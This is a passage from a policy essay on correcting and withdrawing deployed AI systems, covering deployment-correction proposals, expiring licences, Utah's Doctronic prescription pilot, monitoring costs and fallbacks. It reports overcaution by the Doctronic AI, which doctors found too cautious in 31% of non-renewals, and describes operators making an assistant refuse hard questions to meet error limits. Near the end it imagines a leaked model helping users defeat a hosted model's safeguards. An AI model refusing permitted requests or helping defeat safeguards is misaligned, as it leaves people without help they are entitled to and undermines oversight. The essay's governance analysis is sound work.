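### Proposals for correcting released models

Most of these ideas have appeared in earlier proposals. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) urged developers of the most capable models to plan for faults after release, much as security teams plan for break-ins. Developers would decide in advance what should trigger a response and who would have the authority to act. They could then block certain users, limit how much people use the model, remove features, forbid high-stakes uses or shut the model down.

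They suggest automatic responses where people would be too slow, and human judgment for problems the developer did not foresee. They also describe the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop it, as the model for letting any duty manager block a topic. They let each developer decide how to divide authority. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the proposal and the call for thresholds and continuous logging.

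A developer may still have good reasons not to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company can lose customers to a less careful competitor if it withdraws a model early, so they suggest industry standards, regulation or financial incentives.

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to take a larger role by connecting information on where organisations use a model, how people use each application and what harm follows. Incident reports alone can't show how common a problem is. Six wrongful refusals would be alarming among 2,000 claims but much less so among two million, and only the usage data would show the total.

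Connected data could also show that 20 local authorities with similar complaints all rely on the same model. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking companies for figures such as the number of users, use by sector and the purpose of users' requests. Voluntary disclosure is quicker to arrange, but companies with something to hide may decline. The paper also recommends linking the evidence to specific corrective action, as US drug regulators do when they add a warning or remove a medicine from sale, but it sets no threshold for acting.

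### Licences that expire

Recent proposals in medicine would make permission to use an AI system temporary. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) suggest licensing medical AI much as doctors are licensed. The system would pass tests and then work under supervision in selected hospitals before it received a licence for specified tasks. A table from the article, reproduced by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, includes new tests every year and regular reports on clinical performance. A licensing board could put the system on probation, require a repair, or suspend or revoke the licence. Hospitals could also switch the system off at their own sites.

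Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. Its licence would cover a defined role in a particular setting and last one or two years. A new federal office, funded by fees from developers, would run the scheme.

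An expiring licence puts the burden of proof on the provider, since permission ends unless someone renews it. But a provider can replace an AI model in a day, while a doctor's knowledge rarely changes that quickly, so a yearly licence would need the same event triggers as a yearly audit. Bergman also argues that oversight should focus on the deployed system, because that is where patients face the risk. A model that is safe for taking a medical history may not be safe for choosing a drug.

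### Utah's temporary permission

Utah has tried a conditional permission. Since January 2026, it has allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions under an arrangement that relaxes some licensing rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term. The state code as of January 2025, reproduced by FindLaw, allowed one 12-month extension, although the office's director has since described terms of one to three years.

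Doctronic must report every month on how often the AI approves and refuses renewals, how often doctors agree, and what users complain about. It must also report any harm to patients that it learns of. If it fails to meet its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void. The office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

In Doctronic's Utah pilot, a doctor reviews each prescription for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Accounts of the next phase differ. The pharmacy benefit company Healthesystems describes a retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases. Reviewing fewer cases makes rare harms harder to rule out. Even if doctors found no dangerous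 renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could be 1.2%. If reviews of all 1,250 patients found none, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%.

The early results also show why a limit must specify how to count agreement. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When that doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases. With a limit of 95%, the system would fail if only the first doctor's agreement counted, but pass if approval by either doctor was enough.

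These doctors work for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review. Doctors also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it didn't recommend renewal, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the 91% figure would apply only to the earlier version.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the programme and complained that nobody had consulted it before the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it won't apply once the AI acts alone. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. Agreeing on the board's role before the launch might have avoided the dispute.

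About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. The state has nevertheless expanded its programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. According to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), these pilots have outside evaluators. This addresses one weakness of the first agreement.

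### Can small providers afford it?

Checking 1,000 answers a month could cost a small company more than it earns from the system, and the company may not have that many answers to check. A strict rule might therefore leave the market to a few large providers.

The best reply is to make the amount of evidence required depend on the possible harm. A small provider could check 200 answers a quarter, which would usually be enough to detect a rise in the error rate from a known 10% to about 17%. That may be acceptable for a tool that suggests library books, but not for one that decides benefits. Customers of the same product could also pool their evidence. Twenty local authorities checking 200 answers each would have 4,000 between them, although the average could hide a fault at one authority.

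Someone still has to pay for the checks. Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent monitors need money and access. A fee that rises with the number of users could pay for outside experts and would cost small providers less. But a company that cannot afford to check whether its system wrongly refuses people benefits should not offer it for benefits decisions.

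### Does it require too much personal data?

Conversations about benefits are sensitive, and a rule that requires fresh evidence could become an excuse to store all of them. But most of the evidence can come from a small sample. The person who decides whether the assistant stays in use needs to know how many answers were wrong and why, and doesn't need the claimants' names to do so.

Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to remove identifying information from the excerpts it sends the state and forbids it from selling user data, even anonymized. The benefits agency could adopt both conditions and delete each sampled conversation once the period for challenging the result ends. These precautions would make some faults harder to trace, which is acceptable in most cases. After a serious incident, an investigator may need to see the full record, with the claimant's permission or clear legal authority.

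### Can operators game the measure?

Suppose the assistant gets 1,200 of 10,000 answers wrong, or 12%. The operator makes it refuse the 1,000 hardest questions, half of which it used to get wrong. It now gets 700 of 9,000 answers wrong, or 7.8%, and meets a 10% limit. But 500 claimants who used to get a correct answer no longer get one.

An operator could also choose easy conversations for the sample or train the assistant on the test questions. No single measure can prevent all of this, so the rule should count refusals separately, as Utah's does, and someone outside the agency should draw the sample and keep some test questions secret. Incident reports and claimants' ratings are a further check, because an operator would find it harder to improve all of these results without improving the assistant.

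Fixed limits still have an advantage over case-by-case judgment, even though operators can aim for them, because without a limit an operator can explain away any result after seeing it. The agency could review the measures every year, but it should announce changes before collecting the next round of evidence.

### What happens to people who rely on the system?

Withdrawing a system can do more harm than the fault that prompted it. Suppose the assistant answers 100,000 questions a month and gets 12% wrong. If the agency switched it off, a helpline could answer 30,000 of those questions and would get 5% wrong. Claimants would receive 10,500 fewer wrong answers but also 59,500 fewer right ones. Switching the assistant off would be better only if the average wrong answer did nearly six times as much harm as the average right answer did good.

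The agency may be able to avoid this choice by withdrawing the assistant from only one topic. Suppose 10,000 of the questions are about housing support, and the assistant gets 4,000 of these wrong, while the helpline would get only 500 wrong. If the agency blocked that topic and sent those claimants to the helpline, the assistant's error rate on everything else would be 8.9%, and everyone would still get an answer.

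O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging fallbacks in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suggest that contracts give the developer the right to restrict a model, so that customers know they need a backup. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people could depend on them. A benefits assistant that has run for three years would be much harder to replace, particularly if the agency had closed its helpline.

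The agency should therefore keep enough helpline staff to cover its most urgent topics and practise switching to them once a year. If turning the assistant off would leave claimants without help, the rule has little force, because whoever makes the decision will tend to find reasons to wait.

### What about models that nobody can recall?

An open-weight model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop attendee who called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their plan because most of its restrictions couldn't be enforced on them.

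A condition for continued use can still apply to the organisation that uses the model. If the benefits agency ran its assistant on an open-weight model, a regulator could order the agency to stop, even if other copies stayed in use. The agency could also keep an old version as a fallback for as long as it liked. Many other users rent computers from cloud companies, which still receive usage data, as Stein and colleagues point out. Those companies might also be able to cut off a customer. They cannot do either for people who run a model on their own machines.

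This reply works for public services, employers and hospitals, but not for someone who uses a downloaded model to plan an attack. For that risk, the developer has to make the decision before it releases the weights. It could first offer the model only through its own servers, where it can still restrict or withdraw the model, and publish the weights after a period without serious problems. The delay would limit access somewhat for researchers and small companies, and misuse could still emerge later.

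Open models can also affect the evidence about closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a leaked model that helps users defeat the safeguards on another company's hosted model. The hosted model hasn't changed, but its safety tests no longer reflect the attacks it faces. Its developer would need to treat the leak as voiding those results and test again.
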